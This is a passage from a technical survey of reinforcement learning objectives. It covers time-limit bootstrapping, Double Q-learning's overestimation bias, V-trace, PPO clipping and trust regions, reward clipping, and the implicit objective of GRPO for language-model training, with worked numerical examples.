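The standard agent's policy was therefore wrong for both versions of the task. Pardo and colleagues explain that, away from the goals, a third of its targets left out future rewards. Averaging these with the other targets multiplies the next state's value by 2/3 of 0.99, as if the discount factor were 0.66. With that discount, a goal with a reward of 50 that is six steps away is worth 3.6, while a goal with a reward of 20 that is two steps away is worth 11.5. Bootstrapping at cut-offs changes these values to 41.7 and 17.8, so the agent prefers the farther goal instead of the nearer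 one.

The same team compared versions of PPO on simulated robots, with 10 random seeds per task. On 19 standard tasks scored over a fixed period, PPO performed better and was more stable overall when the agent could see the remaining time. Without that information and without discounting, PPO often diverged. When the one-legged Hopper robot could see the time left, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance.

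For tasks without a time limit, Pardo and colleagues changed only the target at the points where training episodes were cut off. With this change, PPO clearly outperformed standard PPO on Hopper, on the two-legged Walker and on a task of pushing a cube to a series of targets. After training on episodes of a few hundred steps, the Hopper agent could keep going for at least a million steps.

Treating a cut-off as an ending is therefore a mistake if the task has no time limit, though it helped in one recent case. In *Darwin Mobile Agent*, Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to operate smartphone apps, and events such as system crashes cut some episodes short. Setting the future value to zero at these points gave faster learning and higher final success than using the critic's estimate. Beechey and colleagues suggest that a predictable, pessimistic bias may be safer than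 an unreliable critic. They had also chosen tasks on which the model initially had a low success rate, so zero may often have been close to the true value.

A similar problem arises even without a critic when language models write long answers. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. At first, about 40 percent of answers hit the limit and typically scored zero, including any that would have been correct if finished. *DAPO* (2025), a paper on another training system for language models, reports that penalizing such answers adds noise to the reward, and one of its remedies is to leave them out of the loss. But if users will face the same limit, an unfinished answer is a failure, and leaving it out changes the task.

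Some algorithms cut off future rewards as part of their stated objective. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) multiply both the reward and the discount factor by a number below 1 whenever a robot breaks an operating limit. They prove that, with a suitable constant added to the reward, this corresponds to maximizing reward under a constraint on the probability of "survival", where each violation carries a chance of ending the episode.

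### The maximum of noisy estimates

Q-learning moves its estimate of each action's value toward the target *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*), where the maximum is over the actions available in the next state. The maximum tends to pick actions whose estimates are too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently wrong by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The larger estimate is +1 three times in four and −1 otherwise, so it averages 0.5 even though each estimate is correct on average.

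van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, give a formula for *m* actions of equal value whose errors are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The probability that every error is below *x* is ((1 + *x*)/2)^*m*, and the expected maximum works out as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a \epsilon_a\right]=\frac{m-1}{m+1}$$

The bias is 0.33 for two actions, 0.60 for four and 0.82 for ten. The maximum can be too high even if the errors aren't random or independent. If the errors sum to zero across the *m* actions and their mean square is *C*, the maximum exceeds the true value by at least √(*C*/(*m* − 1)).

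This bias can change the agent's choices because it varies from state to state, whereas raising all values by the same amount would not. Suppose an agent can take a certain reward of 0.5 or move to a state with ten actions that are all worth 0 but whose estimates have these uniform errors. At γ = 0.9, the average target for the move is 0.9 × 0.82 = 0.74, so the agent will tend to prefer the worthless option. Bootstrapping then passes the inflated value back to earlier states.

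Double Q-learning reduces the bias by keeping two sets of estimates. It picks the action with the highest estimate in one set and takes that action's value from the other. If the errors in the two sets are independent, the second set doesn't systematically overestimate the value of the chosen action, and the target for moving is 0 on average in the example. When the actions have different true values, the method can underestimate the value of the best one, because it sometimes picks a worse action.

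Van Hasselt and colleagues adapted this idea to DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network. DQN keeps an older copy of its network to compute targets. Their Double DQN uses the current network to choose the action and the older copy to estimate that action's value. They tested both methods on 49 Atari games, with settings tuned for DQN, and scaled the scores so that random play was 0 percent and human play 100 percent. The median score was 93.5 percent for DQN and 114.7 percent for Double DQN. DQN overestimated values in all 49 games. In two games with extreme overestimation, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its scores fell as its estimates rose.

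The overestimation is a side effect researchers have known about since 1993. It isn't always harmful, since DQN played Pong optimally despite it. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) notes that Double DQN doesn't remove it completely. The older copy of the network that Double DQN uses comes from the same training run, so its errors are not independent of the current network's.

### The policy that V-trace evaluates

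Large training systems often collect data with a slightly outdated policy, μ, while a central program updates the current policy, π. Weighting each TD error by the importance ratio π/μ corrects for the difference, but the ratio can be very large and make the updates noisy. Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, introduced V-trace, which limits the ratio to a maximum of ρ̄. The critic then learns the value of neither μ nor π, but of the policy

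$$\pi_{\bar\rho}(a\mid s)=\frac{\min\left(\bar\rho\,\mu(a\mid s),\,\pi(a\mid s)\right)}{\sum_b \min\left(\bar\rho\,\mu(b\mid s),\,\pi(b\mid s)\right)}$$

V-trace's critic learns the value of a policy that chooses each action in proportion to the smaller of ρ̄μ and π. Each action appears in the data with probability μ, and V-trace weights it by the smaller of ρ̄ and π/μ, so its overall weight is the smaller of ρ̄μ and π. The critic stops changing when the TD errors average zero under these weights, and the value of that policy satisfies the same condition. The result holds exactly for a critic that can represent every state's value.

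Suppose action A earns 0 and action B earns 1, and then the episode ends. The old policy chose B with probability 0.1, and the current one chooses it with probability 0.8. At ρ̄ = 1, the weights are 0.2 for A and 0.1 for B, so the critic learns a value of 0.33, although the true value under the current policy is 0.8. The critic learns 0.67 if ρ̄ is 4, and 0.8 if ρ̄ is 8 or more.

This can change an earlier decision. If the agent can take a certain reward of 0.5 or enter this state, the critic with ρ̄ = 1 ranks the certain reward higher, although entering is better under the current policy. The gap shrinks as the policy that collects the data gets closer to the current policy.

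V-trace has a second limit, c̄, on the ratios that carry later TD errors back to earlier states. Espeholt and colleagues show that it affects how fast the critic learns but not the values it reaches. They deliberately accept less accuracy from both limits in exchange for lower variance, and IMPALA states what the critic learns as a result. *Off-policy Learning with Excursion Policies* (2026) extends this analysis by showing that averaging the limited ratio with 1 is equivalent to running V-trace with a mixture of μ and π as the target policy and a correspondingly adjusted limit.

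### Value models in long language model answers

PPO uses λ twice, in the critic's targets and in the advantage estimates that train the policy. A common default, 0.95, comes from robot and game tasks, where rewards arrive throughout the episode. A language model usually gets one score at the end. At λ = 0.95, the direct weight of that score in the critic's target is 0.006 for a token 100 places earlier and practically zero for one 1,000 places earlier. The rest of the target depends on the critic's own estimates for the tokens in between.

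In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) identified this as one of two causes of PPO's failure on long mathematical reasoning. The other was the common practice of starting the critic from a reward model, which is trained only on finished answers and tends to score unfinished ones low. The critic therefore underestimated the value of early tokens, which distorted their advantages, and answers became much shorter.

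To remedy this, the team trained the critic on full returns from a fixed policy before reinforcement learning began, then kept λ = 1 for the critic and used a lower λ for the policy. With a 32-billion-parameter model and a limit of about 8,000 tokens, ordinary PPO reached 5.6 percent accuracy on problems from the AIME, a US mathematics competition, and PPO with these changes reached 41.9 percent. GRPO, a popular method without a critic, reached 35.8 percent.

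Initializing the critic from the reward model was a mistake, since the two models predict different things. Setting λ below 1 in the policy's advantages, by contrast, deliberately accepts some bias in exchange for lower variance. When λ was 1 for the policy as well as the critic, accuracy was only 29.4 percent, compared with 41.9 percent when the policy's λ was 0.99. Yuan and colleagues argue that a separately trained critic adds no bias to the policy gradient, but their derivation removes only the baseline. When λ is below 1, the returns also include the critic's estimates, so its errors can still bias the gradient.

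*S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same split in models of up to 397 billion parameters. The critic learns from full returns, while the policy uses λ = 1 − 1/(1.5*T*) for an answer of *T* tokens. For long answers of any length, the last TD error then reaches the first token with a weight of about 0.51. On the largest model, critic-based training averaged 87.3 percent on five benchmarks, compared with 85.1 percent for a modern variant of GRPO. That run left out the prompt-selection step used on the smaller models.

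Removing bootstrapping does not make a critic accurate. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) set λ to 1 and tested whether PPO's critic correctly identified which parts of an answer raised or lowered the chance of success. They estimated the true chance at several points by having the model finish the answer many times from each. The critic got the direction of change right 50.3 percent of the time early in training and 45.9 percent at the end, no better than guessing. At λ = 1 the critic serves only as a baseline, so these errors make the policy update noisier without changing its average. At a lower λ, they would also bias the update.

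Critics may predict value poorly because of how they represent an answer. *Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026) reports a standard critic that predicted its targets worse than a constant would, and attributes the failure to the critic's design rather than to token-level value learning. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) proposes a critic that reasons in writing before it gives a value. In *TPPO*, a critic that adds up a contribution from each token got the direction right 52.7 percent of the time, against 50.7 percent for a standard critic with the same loss. The method scored 7.0 and 8.4 points higher than PPO in mathematics on two base models, but it also changed the critic's loss, so better value tracking may not account for the whole gain.

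## What does clipping do to the objective?

Even with exact advantages, PPO would not fully follow the policy gradient. It makes several updates on each batch of data, and clipping removes part of the gradient as the policy moves away from the one that collected the batch. In practice, this changes how far the policy moves on each batch and restricts rare actions much more tightly than common ones, though in theory it need not change the final policy.

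### The clipped surrogate

Reusing a batch saves data, but the data come from the old policy. PPO therefore multiplies each action's advantage *A* by its importance ratio, written ρ here. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, limited the effect of this ratio with the surrogate

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\right)\right]$$

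The clip function moves any ratio outside the range to the nearer end. With the common setting of ε = 0.2, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2. The sign of the advantage and the size of the ratio determine whether a gradient flows:

| | Ratio inside the range | Ratio outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | A gradient flows and makes the action more likely | Above 1.2, no gradient flows. Below 0.8, the gradient still makes the action more likely |
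| Negative advantage | A gradient flows and makes the action less likely | Below 0.8, no gradient flows. Above 1.2, the gradient still makes the action less likely |

In the two-decision environment, continuing has a probability of 0.5 and an advantage of 0.36. If updates raise the probability to 0.6, the ratio is 1.2 and the action's term in the surrogate is 0.432. Clipping keeps the term at 0.432 when the ratio is 1.3, so its derivative there is zero. If updates instead lowered the ratio to 0.7, the minimum would be the unclipped 0.252 rather than the clipped 0.288, and the gradient would push the probability back up. Without the minimum, the gradient would also be zero for an action whose probability had moved this far in the wrong direction. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tried that version in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* and found it performed extremely badly.

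Every ratio equals 1 when training on a fresh batch begins, so the first update follows the gradient of the unclipped surrogate. Clipping affects only later updates on the same batch, or updates on data collected by an older policy.

### Why this is not a trust region

A trust region is the set of policies close enough to the old one that the surrogate reliably predicts improvement. PPO's predecessor, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), enforces a trust region directly by limiting the KL divergence between the old and new policies while maximizing the unclipped surrogate. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. To compute it here, we draw actions from the old policy and average the logarithm of the ratio of each action's old probability to its new one.

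Schulman and colleagues argued that clipping removes the incentive to move a ratio outside the range, but a zero gradient doesn't hold a ratio in place or pull it back once it has moved too far. Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, point out that clipping also doesn't limit the size of the step that takes a ratio out of the range. In one of their tests, the action was a single number. The reward peaked near −0.9 and was pure noise outside the interval from −1 to −0.8. An agent that drew its actions from a bell curve found the peak and narrowed the curve, but after about 10 iterations it drifted away. When the curve is narrow, one action far from the mean can produce a very large update, and the noisy rewards outside the interval give the agent little information about how to return. A penalty on the KL divergence reduced the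 problem, because it produces a gradient back towards the old policy.

Updates for other actions in the batch can also push a clipped ratio further out, because all the actions' probabilities depend on the same network parameters. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang and colleagues proved that a small step does this whenever the gradient of the whole surrogate points in a direction that moves the ratio outwards. This condition held for 25 to 45 percent of a million samples from benchmark tasks, depending on the task. Ratios above 4 occurred on almost every task, although the upper clipping limit was 1.2.

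A ratio inside the clipping range does not bound the KL divergence either, because it depends only on the action the agent took. Suppose three actions have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the batch contains only the first. Training could leave the first probability at 0.5 and change the others to 0.4999 and 0.0001. The sampled ratio would be exactly 1, but the KL divergence would be 1.78, and it would grow without limit as the smallest probability approached zero.

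For long answers from a language model, even a true trust region guarantees improvement only if it is tiny. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for answers of *T* tokens with scores between −1 and 1, the expected score rises by at least the surrogate's gain minus 2*T*(*T* − 1)*D*². *D* is the largest total variation distance at any token, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the next-token probabilities. At 1,000 tokens, the subtracted term reaches 1 when *D* is only about 0.0007. The paper also proves a bound that uses the average distance instead of the largest and is tighter for long answers.

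### The mirror-learning reply

Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster (2022), in *Mirror Learning*, argue that PPO does not need a trust region to have a guarantee. They rewrite its surrogate, in each state, as the expected advantage under the new policy minus a penalty that they call the drift:

$$\text{drift}=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\max\left(0,\ \left(\rho-\operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\right)A\right)\right]$$

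For an action with a ratio of 1.3 and an advantage of 0.36, the expression inside the brackets is 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036, the amount clipping removed. The drift is never negative, and it is zero when every ratio is within the range, so its gradient is zero at the old policy.

For any penalty with these properties, Kuba and colleagues prove that repeatedly maximizing the expected advantage minus the drift never lowers the expected return and eventually reaches the highest possible return. Training cannot converge to a worse policy because a small enough change towards a better one would increase the expected advantage by more than it increased the drift. Under these conditions, clipping changes the intermediate policies but not the final expected return.

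The proof assumes that the advantages are exact, that the data cover every state and that each update finds the exact maximum. A practical agent approximates the objective with samples and improves it by a method such as gradient ascent, as *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes. This difference mattered in another test by Hsu and colleagues, in which about half of 100 actions earned nothing, about half earned around 0.5, and one earned 1 on average. PPO with clipping settled on the mediocre actions in about half of the runs. When a batch does not include the best action, PPO makes the mediocre ones more likely, so the best action becomes even less likely to appear in the next batch. With a learning rate 100 times lower, 15 percent of runs still got stuck, while a version with a KL penalty succeeded in all 20 runs. With 1,000 actions, the KL version found the best one in only about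 30 percent of runs, and clipping did so in less than 10 percent.

The theorem also holds with no drift, when each update makes the policy choose the highest-valued action in every state. Limiting the size of updates is therefore unnecessary when the values are exact, so the theorem cannot explain why clipping helps when they are estimates. Kuba and colleagues checked their predictions in three small environments, with one random seed each, but the penalties they tested did not include PPO's clipping penalty.

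### How much of PPO's lead came from clipping

Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks with three seeds each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best KL penalty averaged 0.74. Without clipping or a penalty, the average was −0.39, mainly because of a very low score on one task.

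Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, questioned whether clipping explained PPO's lead over TRPO. They found nine other changes in the standard PPO code that the PPO paper barely mentioned or omitted. These included rescaling rewards and observations, clipping the critic's updates, using a special network initialization and lowering the learning rate during training. They trained agents on two tasks with all 16 combinations of four of these changes. Reward scaling, initialization and the falling learning rate each had a marked effect.

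They then added the changes to TRPO and removed them from PPO. Each average score below comes from at least 80 trained agents:

| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the code changes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the code changes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO with code changes but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

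When PPO with its usual code changes is compared to plain TRPO, as in earlier benchmarks, PPO leads by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. When neither algorithm has the changes, PPO trails by 56 points on Walker2d and leads by 99 on Hopper and 88 on Humanoid. When both have them, PPO leads on Walker2d and Hopper, but TRPO leads by 224 on Humanoid. Most of PPO's lead in the first comparison therefore came from the code changes.

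PPO without clipping did far better in Engstrom and colleagues' test than in Schulman and colleagues' 2017 test. Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and code changes for it, whereas the 2017 comparison varied only the clipping and penalty settings. The policy learning rates they chose were roughly 4 to 7.5 times lower than those for ordinary PPO, depending on the task. The smaller steps probably helped limit how much each update changed the policy, as clipping otherwise does.

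Their measurements during training are consistent with this. On Humanoid, the largest ratios in the PPO runs regularly exceeded the clipping limit, but the average KL divergence stayed within the limit used for TRPO. The average KL divergence rose throughout training without the code changes but peaked halfway through with them, although the clipping rule was the same.

### How well the surrogate tracked the reward

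*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom et al., 2018) tested whether PPO and TRPO follow the gradient that justifies them. Standard implementations estimate this gradient from about 2,000 steps of experience. On the Humanoid task, the researchers compared such estimates with a near-exact gradient computed from 10 million steps. Their directions were only weakly similar, and the similarity fell as training progressed. In some cases it was zero or negative, even though the agents kept improving.

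The critics fitted their training targets well, but on Walker2d their values differed from the actual returns by about 50 percent. They were still useful, since agents trained without a baseline scored almost 10 times worse.

Ilyas and colleagues also measured the surrogate and the true reward at points along the direction of an update, estimating the reward from a million steps of experience at each point. Early in training, the two rose and fell together. Later, steps that increased the surrogate often lowered the true reward. With far more data for each update, TRPO's surrogate matched the reward much better, but PPO's updates still often led to lower reward. Much of TRPO's mismatch was therefore sampling noise, but PPO's seems to have come partly from the surrogate itself. These measurements cover single updates on robot tasks, so they do not show that PPO was optimizing some other goal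 over a whole run.

### Rare actions have less room to grow

Because the ratio limit is relative, the absolute change it allows depends on the token's starting probability. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise by 0.1 before its gradient stops, but a token at 0.01 can rise by only 0.002. The upper limit never applies to a token that starts above 0.833, because 1.2 times its probability is more than 1. *BandPO* (2026) makes both points about fixed ratio limits in general.

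The same rule allows large falls in the probability of common tokens. Qi and colleagues compare a token that rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 with one that falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The rare token's ratio is 100, so PPO cuts off its gradient if its advantage is positive. The common token's ratio is 0.81, which is still inside the range, although its probability changes by 19 times as much. The total variation distance between two policies is half the average of |ρ − 1| over tokens drawn from the old policy. PPO in effect estimates this average from a single token, and for a rare token the estimate can be far from the true distance.

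Over many updates, the asymmetry can make a policy abandon its best action. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization*, give an example with three actions that earn 1, 0.5 and −50 and start with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. In their simplified version of PPO, each update samples one action and moves its probability to the clipping limit, and the other two actions share the difference equally:

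- With probability 0.6, the agent samples the second-best action, which rises to 0.72, and the best action loses 0.06.
- With probability 0.2, it samples the best action, which gains 0.04.
- With probability 0.2, it samples the worst action, which falls to 0.16, and the best action gains 0.02.

The best action therefore loses 0.024 in probability on average, and after six updates its expected probability is about 0.001. The policy comes to favour the second-best action because that action was more common at the start, which made it more likely to be sampled and let its probability grow more each time. To remedy this, Wang and colleagues widen the clipping range for unlikely actions while keeping the policy change within a KL limit.

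### Clipping in language models

This asymmetry affects many of a language model's choices because most tokens in its large vocabulary have tiny probabilities. GRPO, which scores each answer against others to the same prompt, uses the same clipping rule as PPO. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, found that with an upper limit of 1.2, the rule mostly stopped the gradients of connecting words such as "therefore", "if" and "but", which often determine where an argument goes next. With a higher limit, clipping became much less frequent and mainly affected common words such as "is" and "the".

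The training system DAPO raises only the upper limit, usually to 1.28, a change called Clip-Higher. *UP* (2026) calculates that this still lets a token with a probability of 0.01 rise by only 0.0028 before its gradient stops. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, found that the change delayed the collapse of a model's answers into a few repeated patterns but did not prevent it. Clipping at the lower limit tends to increase randomness, the opposite of clipping at the upper limit, according to *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

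Qi and colleagues instead replace the ratio test with an estimate of how much the whole next-token distribution has changed. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) explains that the simplest form of this method limits the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. With a limit of 0.1, a token's probability could rise from 0.01 to at most 0.11, or fall from 0.99 to no lower than 0.89. In training a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics, the method was more stable than GRPO and led to higher scores on AIME problems. It still applies the same limit to every position in an answer, which *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) questions.

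In *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of the importance ratios and the clipping rule in GRPO's surrogate. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, using answers from older versions of the model. One variant kept the clipping rule but removed the ratios from the gradient, using them only to decide which tokens to ignore. It performed almost identically to GRPO, while plain REINFORCE, which has neither ratios nor clipping, collapsed. The results were similar for a 3-billion-parameter model that learned to use software tools.

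Clipping may partly explain why the ratios mattered so little. Many of the tokens it leaves in the update have ratios close to 1, so multiplying by them has little effect. But a wider clipping range, from 0.4 to 3, also worked without the ratios. It sped up learning without destabilizing it, except when all the data came from the initial model.

The ratios can matter more when the data come from a very different policy. Yao and colleagues give an example with three actions that earn 0, 0.8 and 1. A fixed policy collects the data, choosing these actions with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, so the average reward is 0.58. Without ratios or clipping, the push towards the second action is 0.6 × 0.22 = 0.132, compared with 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.042 for the best action, and the policy converges to the second-best action. Exact ratios would correct for how often each action appears in the data and restore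 the true gradient.

The language models in these experiments needed clipping to keep the policy from moving too far on answers that were already out of date. PPO did well without clipping in Engstrom and colleagues' robot experiments, but those agents learned from recent data, and their carefully tuned step sizes kept the policy from moving too far.

### Clipping the reward

Some programs also clip the reward, which changes the objective directly. The 2015 version of DQN set every positive reward in Atari games to 1 and every negative one to −1, so that one learning rate would suit games with very different scoring systems. Ignoring discounting, two rewards of 1 then count for more than one reward of 100, because the clipped totals are 2 and 1. The agent is therefore trained to maximize something closer to the number of scoring events than to the score, although researchers still judge it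 by the score.

Clipping the reward makes no difference in Pong, where every point is worth 1 or −1. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost at least 200, but after clipping both are worth 1. Agents trained on the clipped reward learned to collect pellets but not to chase ghosts.

In 2016, van Hasselt and colleagues at DeepMind introduced Pop-Art, which removes the need for reward clipping. It rescales the critic's targets to a standard size as training proceeds and adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions, converted back to game points, stay the same. This preserves the relative sizes of rewards, and a Ms. Pac-Man agent trained this way did chase ghosts. Overall performance across Atari games was about as good as with clipping.

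Pohlen and colleagues, also at DeepMind, took another approach in 2018. They left the rewards alone and compressed the action values with the function

$$h(z)=\operatorname{sign}(z)\left(\sqrt{|z|+1}-1\right)+0.01\,z$$

Compression turns a return of 2 into 0.75 and a return of 100 into 10.05, so the agent still prefers the larger one. The best policy stays the same in a deterministic environment, but in a random one the compression makes the agent avoid risk. An even chance of 100 or nothing has an average compressed value of 5.02, while a certain 40 has a compressed value of 5.80, so the agent takes the 40 even though the gamble averages 50.

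PPO programs for robot tasks use a milder form of clipping. According to Engstrom and colleagues, the standard code divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of rewards, and it also clips rewards, usually to between −5 and 5 or −10 and 10. Dividing by a positive constant does not change which policy is best, but it can affect training because other settings, such as the limit on the critic's updates, do not scale with the reward. The divisor in the standard code changes during training, so the same event can earn different rewards at different times. Hsu and colleagues found that a constant divisor worked just as well.

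## Which objective does GRPO optimize?

GRPO clips importance ratios as PPO does, but it also rescales the rewards before computing the update. When each answer is either right or wrong, the rescaling changes the objective from the average success rate to the average of a nonlinear function of each prompt's success rate. At common group sizes this function is nearly linear, so GRPO's objective is closer to the average success rate than it is in the usual formula. The penalty that keeps the model near a reference model departs further from its stated form.

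### Scoring answers against a group

Researchers at DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024. For each prompt, the model writes a group of *G* answers, often 8 or 16. If answer *i* earns reward *r_i*, its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in the answer gets this advantage. If two of eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58.

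The full surrogate is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\,\hat D_{i,t}\Big)\right]$$

where ρ is a token's importance ratio and |*o_i*| is the length of the answer, which has effects of its own. The last term estimates how far the model has moved from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and β sets the weight of this penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective even without clipping, length or the penalty, so we can leave those out at first.

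### From weights to an objective

As Davis and Recht showed, the average update is the gradient of a function of the success probability *p*, which we can call *h*. To see how the weights determine *h*, take one answer in a group and suppose that *s* of the other answers are right. The code gives this answer a weight of *b_s* if it is right and *a_s* if it is wrong. The derivation has three steps:

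1. An answer's probability times the gradient of its log probability is the gradient of the probability itself. Averaging over all possible answers therefore gives *b_s* times the gradient of the right answers' total probability, plus *a_s* times the gradient of the wrong answers' total probability.
2. These totals are *p* and 1 − *p*, so the average is (*b_s* − *a_s*)∇*p*.
3. The number *s* follows a binomial distribution. Averaging over it gives *h*′(*p*)∇*p*, where

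$$h'(p)=\sum_{s=0}^{G-1}(b_s-a_s)\binom{G-1}{s}p^s(1-p)^{G-1-s}$$

The slope *h*′(*p*) is the weight the algorithm gives to a small gain in success probability. For plain REINFORCE, *b_s* − *a_s* is always 1, so *h* = *p*. Rejection sampling averages over only the right answers, so *b_s* = *G*/(*s* + 1) and *a_s* = 0, which gives *h*′(*p*) = (1 − (1 − *p*)^*G*)/*p*. As the group size *G* grows, this approaches 1/*p*, the slope of log *p*.

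For GRPO, Davis and Recht first replace the group's mean and standard deviation with their true values, *p* and √(*p*(1 − *p*)). The difference between the two weights is then 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is the slope of 2 arcsin √*p*. In real groups, the mean and standard deviation depend on the sampled answers, and the general formula gives much flatter weights:

| Method | *p* = 0.01 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.99 |
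|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling, very large groups | 100 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Rejection sampling, groups of 8 | 7.7 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| GRPO, idealized | 10.1 | 2.0 | 10.1 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 2.6 |

The idealized formula gives a gain on a very hard prompt five times the weight of the same gain on a medium one. With groups of 8, the ratio is only 1.4. The weight cannot exceed √(*G* − 1), which is 2.6 for groups of 8, 3.9 for groups of 16 and 7.9 for groups of 64.

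A common criticism of GRPO is that it has a "difficulty bias" towards very easy and very hard prompts. A variant called Dr. GRPO removes the division by the standard deviation. This makes *b_s* − *a_s* always equal to 1 − 1/*G*, so the average update is (*G* − 1)/*G* times the gradient of *p*, as *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) also derives. With groups of 8, every prompt has a weight of 0.875, compared with 1.9 to 2.6 for GRPO. At this group size, dividing by the standard deviation mostly acts like multiplying the learning rate by two to three, with a mild tilt towards very easy and very hard prompts.

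A prompt with a larger weight can still get a smaller update. If the success probability *p* is a sigmoid of one parameter, its gradient is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at *p* = 0.01. Even after weighting, the average update in idealized GRPO is 0.5 on the medium prompt and about 0.1 on the hard one.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) measures the tilt on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with success rates from 64 attempts each by an 8-billion-parameter model. Without the division, prompts with success rates below 10 percent or above 90 percent account for 13.9 percent of the total update size. Idealized GRPO raises their share to 24.7 percent. In a simulated training run with groups of 8, their share was 14.3 percent without the division and 17.0 percent with it. To come within 5 percent of the idealized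 update, a group needs 11 answers for a prompt with success rate *p* = 0.5 and 69 for one with *p* = 0.05.

### Groups that are all right or all wrong

The weights flatten out mainly because the answers in many groups are all right or all wrong, so every reward equals the mean and the update is zero. This happens with probability *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*. At *p* = 0.01, a group of 8 is all wrong 92 percent of the time. Most of the remaining groups have a single right answer, whose advantage is 2.65, so the model learns from rare but large updates.

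Bay and Yearick calculate that 44 percent of groups of 8 attempts on Big-Math would give no update, as would 17 percent of groups of 64. For 11 percent of the problems, the model's 64 attempts had either all succeeded or all failed.

DAPO discards such groups and samples more until the batch is full. Whether this changes the objective depends on what replaces them. If the program moves on to other prompts, the relative weights stay the same, because the discarded groups contributed nothing. If it keeps sampling the same prompt until it gets a mixed group, the average update is divided by the probability of a mixed group. With groups of 8, this changes the weights from 2.6, 1.9 and 2.6 to about 34, 1.9 and 34.

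The remaining mixed groups also distort the advantage estimates. At *p* = 0.99, a right answer's true advantage before division by the standard deviation is 0.01, but in a mixed group of 8 it is at least 0.125, because at least one answer must be wrong. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that the division doesn't remove this distortion. Averaged over all groups, including those with no update, Dr. GRPO still follows the gradient of *p* up to a constant factor.

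Another approach is to add artificial wrong answers to groups where every answer is correct. According to the formula in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026), adding one to a group of 8 gives each real answer an advantage of 0.33, and adding eight gives 0.97. Adding more always raises the advantage, but the paper warns that a larger advantage does not lead to better performance.

### Rewards with more than two values

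The division has a stronger effect when rewards can take many values, because it discards their scale. If seven of eight answers earn 0.70 and one earns 0.71, the advantages are the same as if seven had earned 0 and one had earned 1. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) points out that if such small differences are noise in the reward, the noise produces full-sized updates. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that as the variance of a prompt's rewards shrinks, the noise in the update grows at least in inverse proportion to that variance.

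With groups of two, GRPO gives the better answer +1 and the worse one −1, regardless of how much their rewards differ. This can make it favour a way of answering that has a lower average reward. Suppose one way of answering always earns 0.6, while another earns 0.5 with probability 0.7 and 1 with probability 0.3. The second has the higher average, 0.65, but the first wins 70 percent of the comparisons between them, so GRPO with groups of two favours the first. With very large groups, GRPO favours the second because its average reward is higher.

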